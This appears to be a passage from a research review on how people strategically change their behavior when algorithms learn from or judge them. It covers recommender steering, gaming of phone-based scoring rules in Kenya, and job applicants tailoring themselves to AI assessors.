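A better test would vary how the AI learns, which players in the 2023 experiments had to guess. Suppose an AI proposer wants to keep as much of the $10 as possible and is deciding between offering $3 and offering $5. If people always accept $5, it keeps $5. If it offers $3, it keeps $7 when people accept, so the low offer earns more on average only if they accept it more than 71 percent of the time. A fall in acceptance from 75 to 65 percent would make this AI offer $5. The same rejections would have no effect on an AI that copied the offers of human proposers. Players who are deliberately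 teaching the AI should therefore behave differently depending on which AI they think they are training, while players acting on reflex should not. Treiman and colleagues predict that players would become more punitive toward an AI that maximizes its own reward.

### How people act and how they want a machine to act

Treiman and her coauthors regard the shift as a bias in the training data. On this view, a system should learn from the control group, whose choices show how people bargain when they aren't training anything, and use the training group's choices only after correcting them. This makes sense for an AI that has to predict which offers people will accept, or that bargains for someone and should accept the offers that person would accept.

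But one could also argue that the training group supplied the better evidence of values. A player in the control group only decides whether to accept $3 on these terms. A player who is training an AI may also be deciding how a machine should treat the people it bargains with, which is closer to what its designer needs to know. She gives up money to express her view even when she will never benefit from the training, whereas people who skip videos to steer their own recommendations get a better feed. A system designed on this view would learn to offer fair splits, even to people who would have taken less.

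Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly for aligning AI to people's aspirations, because what people reward in the moment often differs from what they want on reflection. For example, people say they want accurate and honest AI, but they tend to reward agreement when they rate its answers. Kazeev and Phan would therefore train AI to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which they describe as a version of what people want when they think about "the AI they would actually want to encounter". Treiman's players may also have been thinking about the AI they would want to encounter.

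Still, Kazeev and Phan would check accuracy against facts and forecasts, and competence against outcomes, because they don't trust approval as a measure of either. They don't propose inferring aspirations from behavior. They also point out that hiring dedicated raters doesn't solve the problem, since raters without the relevant expertise reward fluent, confident answers. These raters know they are training an AI, so that knowledge evidently isn't enough to make people act on their considered values, and it can have the opposite effect. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist and antisemitic posts, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

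A practical objection to teaching machines our aspirations is that the machines will have to operate among people who don't live up to those aspirations. Treiman told GovTech that people training a self-driving car might drive more carefully than usual. Drivers in St. Louis often run the city's short yellow lights, and she suggested that an AI driving there may have to do the same. A car that had learned only from perfect driving could be a hazard there.

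The car could use both kinds of data, though. It could learn from ordinary driving what the driver behind is likely to do at a yellow light, while careful driving might still be the better guide to how it should pass a school. This works only if the data show which drivers knew they were training the car. Averaging the two kinds would give the car poor predictions of other drivers and a poor standard for its own driving.

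It also helps if people agree on what the machine should do. In the ultimatum game, an even split is an obvious standard of fairness. Treiman and colleagues contrast this with the allocation of donated kidneys, where people disagree about how much weight to give to waiting time, age and urgency. People who knew they were training an AI to allocate kidneys might exaggerate the importance of the factor they cared about. The system would then give most weight to whoever exaggerated most, unless it had other evidence of how strongly people held their views.

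## Music listeners who steer their recommendations

A streaming service bases its recommendations on how people use it, so a listener might skip a song she enjoys because she doesn't want to hear more like it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of strategic behavior in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built, and found that listeners changed their behavior a good deal depending on what they believed about the algorithm. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) had predicted that strategic behavior by users, if it existed at all, would be limited and mostly cooperative.

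### The guilty-pleasure song

The experiment rests on a model with two kinds of listener. A naive user responds to each song in whatever way gives her the highest payoff from that song. A strategic user chooses a policy, meaning a rule for responding to songs, that gives her the highest total payoff over all the songs she expects to hear:

Naive: choose the response B that maximizes U(Z, B), where Z is the present song

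Strategic: choose the policy that maximizes the expected value of U(Z₁, B₁) + … + U(Z_T, B_T), given her belief about how the algorithm picks songs

If only one song remains (T = 1), the two policies are the same. The strategic user acts on what she believes about the algorithm, whether or not she is right.

Suppose a listener loves one song by an artist whose other songs bore her. Hearing the whole song is worth 1 unit to her, and pressing "like" is worth another 0.1 because she enjoys expressing her approval. Ten more songs will follow, each normally worth 1. She believes that if the algorithm detects her enthusiasm, five of the ten will be by the same artist and worth only 0.2 each, a total loss of 4 units.

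A naive user listens to the end and presses "like". A strategic user who thinks the algorithm learns from likes also listens to the end but withholds the like, giving up 0.1 to avoid losing 4. If she thinks it learns from listening time, she skips the song after a few seconds, giving up about 1 to avoid losing 4. Her taste is the same in each case, but a naive learner will infer that she is indifferent to the song or even dislikes it.

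### An algorithm that existed only in the instructions

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online and analyzed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each participant used the player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or replay songs.

The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes. In the first session, everyone used the player as they would use Spotify. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third group nothing about how it learned.

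In fact, the player picked every song in both sessions at random. On a real platform, someone who presses "like" more often soon hears different songs, so it is hard to tell whether her beliefs or the songs changed her behavior. Because participants' behavior didn't affect the songs here, systematic differences between the groups had to come from the instructions.

| Comparison | Songs liked or disliked | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
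| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heard that likes matter, against heard nothing | +2.9 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Heard that listening time matters, against heard nothing | −3.0 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Expected recommendations, against did not | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

People told that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time mattered. The ratio is 1.9 in the paper's abstract, but 1.8 when calculated from these averages.

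The effects on listening time were weaker. Telling people what the algorithm tracked did not clearly change their average listening time. Those told that listening time mattered seemed to divide their time less evenly among songs, as they would if they stayed longer on favorites and left other songs early, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). People who expected recommendations spent roughly a fifth less time on each song.

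The group that was told nothing rated more songs than the group that was told about listening time. Cen and colleagues infer that people already assume likes affect their recommendations. If so, members of the first group were steering their recommendations as usual, and their behavior can't serve as a benchmark for how people act when unobserved.

### Were the listeners pleasing the researchers?

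Participants in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call experimenter demand. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this can't explain their results, but only one is convincing.

They point out that participants who expected recommendations behaved differently on every measure, even though each participant read only one description of the study's purpose and so couldn't guess what the researchers were comparing. But participants could guess that people testing a music algorithm would like plenty of feedback without knowing about the other group. Those who expected recommendations also gave more ratings partly because they heard more songs in the same five minutes. The paper's appendix shows that the increase in ratings per song was too small to distinguish from zero. These participants may have moved through songs quickly to teach the algorithm,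 or because they were impatient to reach the recommendations.

The second argument is better. People who heard about listening time pressed "like" and "dislike" less often, although their instructions didn't mention either button. People who were only following instructions would have changed how long they listened, but not how often they pressed the buttons. The paper also reports that people who heard about likes "significantly" changed how they varied their listening time, but that is another result with p = 0.06.

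The third argument is that younger participants responded to the promise of recommendations with more quick skips and fewer likes, while older ones did the opposite, but the paper's figures don't show this. Both age groups rated more songs, by 2.7 for the younger and 4.4 for the older, and both skipped more, though the increase was clear only among the younger. Even if the groups had responded in opposite ways, people of different ages might try to please researchers differently.

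Under the model, information about likes and listening time should also affect mainly people who expect recommendations, since the others have nothing to gain from how the algorithm learns. It affected both groups about equally, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. Listeners may have been following habits from Spotify or the researchers' hints. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people respond to what they think an algorithm is tracking, but weaker evidence that they do so to get better recommendations.

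People do describe that motive when asked. In a survey after the experiment, about 47 percent of participants reported clearly strategic behavior on their own platforms, 28 percent reported none, and the rest gave unclear answers. The 47 percent is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of the behavior, which may have encouraged people to say yes. Still, many answers were specific. One participant hated a Blink-182 song that came up in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others keep separate accounts for links that friends send them.

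*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a similar result from 100 American TikTok users, about 60 percent of whom said they acted deliberately to shape their feeds.

### Good recommendations from misleading data

Steering can help the platform as well as the user. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, imagine a film service that classifies every viewer as liking horror, comedy, or everything. Suppose a viewer enjoys 80 percent of horror films and 20 percent of comedies. If she clicks on every film she likes, the service classifies her as liking everything and shows her equal amounts of each genre, so she enjoys half of what it recommends. If she ignores all comedies, it shows her almost nothing but horror, and she enjoys nearly 80 percent. The service also gains because it earns money from clicks.

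Her false signal makes up for the service's crude categories. The paper proves that, under a fixed algorithm, steering never lowers the platform's payoff when user and platform want the same thing. It also proves this for some cases where their interests only partly overlap, including this one.

The service might change its algorithm to show less violent content, which includes most of the horror films she enjoys. Its records show that she never clicks on comedies, so it predicts that she will click less. But she ignored comedies to get more horror, and under the new algorithm she might do better by clicking on the comedies she likes and ignoring horror. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform can perfectly predict its payoff under the current algorithm and still expect a loss from a change that would bring a gain.

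A more general result in the same paper shows that the error can be large even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the platform can model any behavior in fine detail. The result proves that such cases exist but doesn't show how often they arise. Naive users, by contrast, respond to each film in the same way whichever algorithm picked it, so the platform can predict the effect of a new algorithm on them as accurately as its user models allow, provided the algorithm treats similar users similarly.

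Better models of users can even make things worse. If the service adds a fourth type of viewer who behaves like the horror fan in disguise, but recommends that type a feed she dislikes, her disguise stops working. She then has to distort her behavior further or accept a worse feed, and the service may get fewer clicks either way.

Comparing two algorithms by how many likes they produce has a similar weakness. Cen and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that users might press "like" more often under a new algorithm because its suggestions are worse and they are trying to correct it.

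So a learner that only has to fill this viewer's feed can use her clicks as they are. But if it uses them to choose a film for her birthday or to train the next model, it will act as though she hates comedies.

Platforms may respond by tracking behavior that users don't think about, such as how fast they scroll. The 2023 paper predicts that this will work only until users find out, and that they will then scroll strategically too and trust the platform less. It recommends removing the reasons to steer, for example by letting people switch between several feeds to suit their mood. Making the system strategyproof, so that nobody gains by misreporting a preference, isn't enough. A feed of videos that everyone dislikes is strategyproof, because ignoring all of them is both the honest response and the best one.

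### Viewers with minority tastes

Haupt and colleagues show that steering can hide what users have in common, even when the platform's goals match its users'. In their model, the platform first shows new users a random mix of videos and then settles on the type that seems to suit them. In one example, a majority likes majority-interest and mainstream videos, while a minority likes niche and mainstream videos and strongly dislikes majority-interest ones.

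Watching a mainstream video makes a minority user look more like the majority, and if the platform misclassifies her, it will recommend videos she dislikes. If she cares enough about future recommendations, she avoids mainstream videos altogether, even though she would enjoy most of them. Majority users watch what they like. A naive learner would conclude that the two groups share no tastes.

The paper also describes minority users watching niche videos they don't enjoy. They would gain nothing from this under the example's rule, because the platform already recommends niche videos to anyone who has watched neither of the other types. But some surveyed TikTok users said they watch or like things that don't interest them in order to see more of the same type.

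One remedy is an automatic incognito mode, in which the platform promises to ignore what people do with mainstream videos so that minority users can watch them safely. But the platform would have less evidence for telling the groups apart, and it would have to keep its promise not to learn from the more honest behavior that results. About 30 percent of the TikTok users said they would watch a wider range of content in a private mode.

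### The effort of steering

Steering also takes patience. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies people who decide sensibly whether to start something but impulsively how long to continue. In one example, a listener wants calm music while she works, but she also loves a singer whose songs distract her, and once she starts on them she keeps listening. The platform profits from long sessions, so it has an incentive to offer that singer's songs. To change this, the listener has to turn down songs she would have enjoyed.

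When other users' habits make the platform's default hard to shift, she will do this only if she looks far enough ahead:

planning horizon > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

Here r is the value she gets from each kind of music, and the horizon is roughly how many future recommendations she takes into account. If calm music is worth 10 units and the singer 8, she has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead to turn down the singer. If the singer is worth 9.5, she has to look more than 20 ahead, because each improved recommendation gains her only half a unit. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, just as a listener who preferred the singer would.

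A button that takes some effort to press would make this easier, because the effort signals real disinterest. If she listens to calm music for half as long as to the singer, and pressing the button takes her 1 unit of effort, the horizon she needs in the first case falls from 5 to 3.5. Shirali assumes that the platform understands users' strategies, so a real platform might be harder to steer.

### Steering other people's feeds

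Platforms often infer one person's tastes from those of similar people, so users can also steer other people's recommendations. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey in which 32 out of 100 people said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence someone else's feed. Some do this in organized campaigns to promote authors they believe the algorithm suppresses.

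Fedorova and colleagues model a platform that can learn only the strongest patterns in its users' ratings. If a small group likes books that nobody else reads, the platform may miss that pattern and recommend bestsellers to them. Readers of bestsellers can fix this by rating a niche book more highly than they personally like it. They have to raise the book's rating enough for the platform to learn the pattern, but not so much that the platform treats them as niche readers. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this strategy improves some people's recommendations and makes nobody's worse.

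The researchers also used records from Goodreads, a book-tracking site, to simulate a campaign. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it on records altered as if 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers had joined in. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A platform that took the altered records at face value would wrongly conclude that readers of bestsellers had come to share the niche readers' tastes.

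## A Kenyan phone app that rewarded behavior

Research on strategic classification aims to choose rules that account for how people will respond to them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for sorting people, for example into those who get a loan and those who don't. The Contestant, who represents the applicants, sees the rule and changes her behavior wherever the benefit outweighs the effort or expense. The Jury then applies the rule to the changed behavior, so it should choose the rule that sorts people best after they respond, even if that rule fits its past records rather badly.

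Such a rule can be very hard to find. Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard for costs in general, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. This holds even if the Jury already knows the right answer for everyone in the population. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, no fast method can always find a rule that is merely locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it.

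The problem is easier when costs have a simple form. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested such a case on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app recorded how people used their phones and in some weeks paid them for seeming to be, for example, high earners.

### How far a reward moves behavior

Suppose the app pays b cents for each call a user makes in a week. Without the payment she would make x₀ calls, and moving away from that number takes effort that grows with the square of the distance. If she makes x calls, her gain is

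b·x − ½·c·(x − x₀)²

where c measures how hard the behavior is to change. One more call earns her b and adds about c·(x − x₀) to her effort. She keeps adding calls until the two are equal, which happens at

x = x₀ + b/c

With b = 2, her behavior shifts by 0.5 if c = 4 and by 4 if c = 0.5. The shift earns her an extra b²/c cents, but the effort it takes offsets half of that gain. When c = 0.5, she earns 8 cents more and the effort offsets 4 of them.

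If c were the same for everyone, everyone's calls would rise by the same amount and the app could subtract it. But suppose one user naturally makes 5 calls and has a c of 4, while another naturally makes 2 and has a c of 0.5. At 2 cents a call, they make 5.5 and 6 calls, so the second user wrongly appears to be the one who naturally calls more.

When some people can fake a behavior more easily than others, and an observer can't tell who they are, the behavior reflects both what people are like and how easily they can pretend. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik call this "muddled information". *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) builds on their idea.

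This confusion gets worse as the reward grows. At half a cent a call, the same two users make about 5.1 and 3 calls, which ranks them correctly. Making the reward ten times larger also makes the differences due to pretending ten times larger, but leaves the natural differences unchanged. An observer with more power over people's outcomes therefore learns less from the behavior it rewards, unless it can measure how hard it is for each person to change that behavior.

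### Choosing a weight that works after people respond

A designer can limit the damage by paying less for the behavior. Suppose the ideal payment to each user equals her natural behavior x₀, which has a variance of 1 across users. Half of users have a cost of 4 and half a cost of 0.5, regardless of their natural behavior. A standard method, trained on records from before the app paid anyone, sets b = 1 because that fits the records perfectly.

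| Rule | Weight b | Average squared error if nobody responds | Average squared error after people respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay everyone the average | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard rule | 1 | 0 | 2.03 |
| Standard rule minus the average shift | 1 | 1.27 | 0.77 |
| Best rule after responses | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Once people change their behavior in response, the standard rule does worse than ignoring behavior altogether. Subtracting the average shift helps, but it doesn't remove the difference between people who find pretending easy and those who find it hard. Lowering the weight to 0.63 shrinks that difference, but it also somewhat underpays people whose natural behavior is high.

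The estimator in the Kenyan study extends this calculation to several behaviors. It chooses the weights that minimize error at x₀ + b/c, whereas a standard method minimizes error at x₀. It tends to move weight away from behaviors that people can change easily, especially if some people can change them much more than others.

Companies more often retrain their model on new data and keep its details secret. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed so that gaming would have a large effect, a standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people changed their behavior in response. Retraining reduced the weight on the behavior people had inflated, so they stopped inflating it. That behavior then looked reliable in the next round of data, and the retrained rule rewarded it again. The rules were still alternating after 1,000 rounds, whereas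 the robust rule had an error of about 7 both in training and in use.

### Measuring what it costs to pretend

The researchers modeled the app on digital lenders, which turn records of phone use into credit scores. About 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. Gaming the scores was a known problem. One fraudster spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they offered weekly rewards of up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) instead.

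The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use. In control weeks, participants received a payment whatever they did, which gave the researchers an estimate of each person's x₀. In other weeks, the app paid for one specific behavior, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The researchers chose the behavior and the amount at random, so people rewarded for texting were, on average, no keener on texting than the other participants. If a reward of 1 cent per call leads people to make about 2 more calls a week, then 1/c is about 2 and c is about 0.5.

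| Behavior | Estimated cost c | Extra per week for a reward of 1 cent each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts cost almost nothing to send, and a person who wants to receive more can ask friends to reply. Calls cost more, and incoming calls depend on somebody else. The average call length hardly changed. Some estimates are imprecise. In a simpler analysis, a reward of one cent per text produced about 25 extra texts a week, with a standard error of 16.

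The measurements also supported much of the model. Participants changed their behavior roughly in proportion to the reward, as quadratic costs imply, although they responded less to deductions than to payments. Behaviors that were easy to change on average also varied more between people. Participants in the top tenth for gaming ability found it at least twice as easy to change their behavior as those in the bottom tenth. Self-described technical skill explained little of this difference, since users who called themselves skilled found it only 9 percent easier on average.

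When Björkegren and colleagues left these unseen differences out of their model, it predicted the performance of disclosed rules no better than if it had assumed that nobody would game them.

### What disclosure cost

In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it guessed was, for example, a high earner or an intelligent person. Some participants faced a standard rule and others a robust one. The standard rule for income paid 0.63 cents per call made, deducted 0.40 cents per text sent, and paid a little for each text received. The robust rule kept most of the payment for calls but deducted only 0.11 cents per text sent. It also paid nothing for texts received and deducted a small amount for texts in the evening.

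Half the design concerned whether to keep the formula secret. Some participants learned only which trait the app was guessing, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn by changing their behavior. The errors below measure how far payments were from what each person should have received, across all the traits.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
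| Formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. The disclosed robust rule's error was 9.3 percent higher than the secret standard rule's, or about 8 percent higher in the 2020 version of the study. The robust rule did about 11 percent worse when disclosed than when secret. EconPapers lists the published version in the *American Economic Review*'s ninth issue of 2026.

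Robust rules may have a smaller advantage for traits in general than for the ones tested. In the appendix to the published version, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they chose traits partly because the two methods produced different rules for them, which favors traits where gaming matters. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was not statistically significant. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income, so basing payments on it was barely better than paying everyone the same amount, even before anyone gamed the app.

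On the other hand, the experiment probably understates the risk of relying on secrecy. The researchers made sure that nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later faced a secret rule for the same trait. Real borrowers have years to share what they learn, and some own 30 SIM cards. Lenders may also have to explain their rules, since European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

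Keeping the formula secret confused people. Among participants who knew only the trait, 61 percent of the estimated changes in behavior went against what the formula rewarded. For instance, people trying to look like high earners seem to have sent more texts and made fewer calls, although those estimates were too imprecise to be sure. When participants saw the formula, 75 percent of the changes went in the rewarded direction. Unlike the music experiment, this one had an actual formula, so the researchers could compare people's guesses with it.

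### When effort carries information

Gaming can also make behavior more informative. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence described how a difficult action can signal a hidden trait if people with the trait find the action easier. For example, an employer can infer something about a worker's ability from her education, even if she learned nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to graduate.

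Suppose, for example, that a reliable borrower naturally makes 3 calls and has a cost of 0.5, while an unreliable one naturally makes 2 and has a cost of 4. With b = 2, the b/c formula adds 4 calls for the reliable borrower and 0.5 for the unreliable one. They then make 7 and 2.5 calls, so the gap between them grows from 1 to 4.5. A lender would want to keep rewarding calls here, even though people can easily change how many they make. In a simulation with costs of this kind, Björkegren and colleagues found that gaming improved even the predictions of standard methods.

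Dropping every behavior that people can easily change has the same problem. A designer has to know whether the people who change a behavior most are the ones with the trait. The Kenyan estimator could use such a connection only through differences that the researchers had measured, such as technical skill. It treated all other variation in people's ability to game the system as unrelated to the trait.

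The same condition applies to preferences. If giving up money is about equally painful for everyone, people who give it to a cause presumably care about that cause. But a rich supporter can give more than a poor one who cares just as much. If supporting the cause is dangerous, donations also reflect who can afford a lawyer or leave the country.

### The burden of a robust rule

A rule can classify people accurately and still burden them. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Dragan and colleagues, 2018) studies institutions that respond to gaming by making their standards stricter. It measures the social burden, which is what people who deserve to pass must spend to pass. It proves that whenever a stricter standard benefits the institution, it also increases this burden, and that the increase can be larger for disadvantaged groups.

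Say a lender approves anyone who makes 10 calls a week, then raises the cutoff to 13 because unreliable applicants are making extra calls. A reliable applicant who naturally makes 11 calls used to qualify without trying and must now make 2 more. A second, equally reliable applicant naturally makes only 9 because airtime is expensive for her. With the cost parameter c set to 1, the first applicant's burden rises from 0 to 2 units and the second's from 0.5 to 8. The second applicant may give up and go without the loan, and it will then look from the lender's records as if she didn't want one.

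The Kenyan rules, by contrast, pay a little for each action and have no cutoff, so lower weights give participants less reason to game them. The formula above and the estimated costs imply that a typical participant would spend effort worth about 2.7 cents a week on gaming the disclosed standard rule for income, but 0.6 cents on gaming the robust one. In this case, the robust rule wastes less effort and is also more accurate.

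That isn't guaranteed, since the estimator minimizes errors and doesn't account for people's effort. If everyone found pretending equally easy, it could subtract the shift and predict perfectly while everyone kept making pointless calls. Björkegren and colleagues show how to add people's effort to the objective, but point out that a company interested only in its own profits has no reason to do so. The robust rule also isn't strategyproof. Its designer has allowed for gaming, but people still gain from it.

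### From incomes to preferences

A system that learns preferences has to solve a version of the same equation. It observes behavior x and must estimate x₀, what the person would do if nothing depended on the behavior. Given b and c, it could subtract b/c from x. The Kenyan researchers could estimate x₀ directly from the control weeks, but a learning system may start observing people after they have been adjusting their behavior for years.

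The published appendix offers a partial solution for this situation. If the designer can still vary the reward at random, they can estimate c from the changes in behavior and then work back to x₀. Suppose a user makes 4 calls a week at 1 cent a call and 6 at 2 cents. Each cent adds 2 calls, so she should make 2 calls with no reward. The method can also work when each person appears in the data only once. The researchers used a single rewarded week per person, averaged over many such samples, and got nearly the same costs as in the full study, though estimates of any one person's natural behavior are noisier.

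But extrapolating to zero assumes that the line stays straight outside the measured range. If being recorded leads the user to make one extra call regardless of the reward, her true x₀ is 1, but the method still gives 2. The control weeks in Kenya have this limitation too. Participants knew the app was still recording them, so those weeks show how they behaved when observed but not rewarded. Treiman and colleagues' control group had the same problem.

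The weaker response to deductions suggests that a learner that measured how people respond to small rewards could misjudge how they respond to penalties, which are usually the concern when the observer is an employer or a state. Threatening people at random to measure their response would be unethical. Reducing an existing penalty for a random group would be more acceptable, if the observer agreed to it and people believed the penalty had been reduced.

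An easier option is to ask people how hard various behaviors are to change. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mainly researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty of changing each behavior. In simulations of a disclosed rule for income, using these answers still gave about four-fifths of the improvement that using the measured difficulty did, but for intelligence it gave none. A preference learner could similarly ask people how hard it would be for others to hide a given opinion, which is less incriminating than asking whether they hold it themselves.

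The absence of measured traits is harder to get around. The Kenyan study had survey answers and test scores to compare with the app's guesses, so the researchers could see when their model of gaming was wrong. The model predicted that disclosing the standard rules would raise the average error from $3.66 to $7.78, but the actual figure was $4.64. People gamed those rules much less effectively than predicted. A preference learner that overestimated pretending this much would overcorrect. It might classify sincere readers of a neutral newspaper as secret dissidents, and it would have no test scores to reveal the mistake.

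Collecting the missing answers in a survey helps only if respondents have nothing to gain or lose from what they say. Björkegren and colleagues cite an experiment in Indonesia in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. In the Kenyan study, the answers participants gave when they joined did not affect their payments.

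The Kenyan researchers also knew b exactly, because they set it. In most other settings, b is whatever people believe the observer will reward or punish, and the participants who had to guess were wrong more often than right. Without information about what people believe or how easily they can pretend, a learner has only the sum x₀ + b/c, which fits any value of x₀. This problem arises when job applicants guess wrongly what an AI rewards, because correcting for the employer's actual rule would move the estimate further from the truth.

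## Employees and job applicants under an employer's AI

Job applicants who learn that an AI will assess them present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report this effect in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, across 12 studies with 13,342 participants. They attribute it to applicants' beliefs about what an AI values, which may not be true of the AI assessing them.

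In most of the studies, researchers told a random group of participants that an AI or algorithm would assess them, and told the others that a person would. Participants then described how they approach tasks or ranked their own strengths.

| Setting | Participants | Measure | AI assessor | Human assessor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freelance job on the website Upwork | 278 | Rating from 1 to 7, higher is more analytical | 4.41 | 4.02 |
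| Imagined college application | 513 | Same range | 6.00 | 5.59 |
| Description of working style | 1,138, including a group with no assessor | Same range | 5.85 | 5.60 |
| Application to join a research pool | 1,789 | Ranking from 10 to 26, lower is more analytical | 16 | 18 |

The freelancers were applying for a real event-planning job, although the researchers couldn't assign them entirely at random. The research pool was also real, and its applicants ranked eight attributes by how well each described them. The score in the table is the median sum of the ranks they gave the four analytical attributes.

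In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), de Bellis says, "We become what we believe AI wants to see," which is a strong description of a shift of less than half a point on a seven-point scale. In a representative sample of Americans, the shift was larger among younger people but didn't measurably depend on how much people knew about AI or whether they liked it. There was weak evidence that it was also larger among the unemployed than among people with jobs, which would make sense if people adapt more when they need the work.

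In the working-style study, some participants answered once for an AI and once for a person, at least four days apart. The researchers imagined an employer who hires anyone scoring above 6. Under that rule, 27 percent of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them.

The cutoff is hypothetical, and the 27 percent includes people who crossed it by chance. Scores averaged about 0.5 points higher with the AI, but the test statistics imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If all that variation were noise and the scores followed a bell curve, roughly a fifth of participants would pass with the AI and fail with the human even if the assessor made no difference. Subtracting the people who would pass only with a human assessor would give a fairer estimate.

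The group with no assessor averaged 5.42, so a human assessor also made people present themselves as more analytical, though less so than an AI did. The no-assessor group is the closest these studies have to an unobserved benchmark, but its members were still describing themselves to researchers, and nobody measured how analytically they actually work.

These participants didn't keep up the change, unlike the players who trained an AI in Treiman's bargaining games. Those who faced the AI first and a person second went back to describing themselves as less analytical. Recording the same people under both assessors can therefore measure how their behavior differs between the two, at least for self-descriptions.

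A secondary result of the same study might be a greater concern for value learning. People assessed by AI also described themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks, and less attentive to ethical and social considerations. A system that took these answers at face value would conclude that people care less about ethics than they tell a human recruiter.

### Correcting for a mistaken belief

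When Goergen and colleagues asked how much the assessor emphasized analytical attributes over intuitive ones, participants rated the AI 5.79 out of 7 and the human 4.19. To test whether this belief caused the shift in self-presentation, the researchers tried to change it by asking one group to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. This group then presented itself much as people with a human assessor did. In another study, participants wrote down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, and then presented themselves as less analytical than the human-assessor group did.

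The belief clearly matters, but these two studies may overstate its effect. Participants could have taken the writing task as a hint about how to answer. In the first study, roughly a fifth of the people who had to write something dropped out, compared with about 3 percent of the others, so the groups were no longer fully comparable.

People can also respond to an AI that isn't there. The researchers surveyed 1,421 real job applicants who had played assessment games made by a hiring software company. The company hadn't told them who or what would judge the results. Applicants who suspected an algorithm were slightly more likely to report adapting their behavior, with a correlation of 0.12. According to the Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, the company's software doesn't use AI. (The survey asked about "an algorithm", though, and a program that scores games could count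 as one.)

Knowing what an AI assessor rewards isn't enough to correct for an applicant's mistaken belief about it. Suppose an applicant for an event planning job would score 5.42 on an analytical scale with no assessor, but presents herself as a 5.85 because she thinks the employer's AI rewards analytical people. It actually rewards intuition. A learner that uses the real rule and assumes she knows it will infer that she has understated her analytical side by 0.43. It will add 0.43 and estimate her natural score at 6.28. That estimate is off by 0.86, twice the error with no correction.

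Knowing the average belief isn't enough either, because applicants' beliefs differ, just as the Kenyan participants differed in how easily they could pretend. The learner could ask applicants what they think the AI rewards, but it would be safer to ask after the decision, because they may answer that question strategically too while they are applying.

The Rotterdam School of Management advises employers to tell applicants which criteria their AI uses. This could remove the mistaken belief, but applicants would then have a reason to adapt to the actual criteria, as the Kenyan participants did when they saw the formula. The distortion might be no smaller, but it would be easier to correct because the employer would know its direction.

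Some employers use an AI for the first stages and leave the final decision to a person. When Goergen and colleagues described such a process to participants, the shift was smaller than with an AI alone but didn't disappear. A learner that recorded only whether a human made the final decision would miss the remaining shift.

### Captions written for ChatGPT

The assessor's identity can change people's work as well as how they describe themselves. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs of daily life. About half of them expected ChatGPT to grade the captions, and the rest expected a graduate student. A caption that ranked in the top 30 percent for its photograph earned a $1 bonus. Because the bonus depended on rank, a judge who was generous to everyone would not make it easier to earn.

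Writers who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, compared with 229), spent less time on each one (85 seconds, compared with 94), and pasted text into more of them (20 percent, compared with 10 percent).

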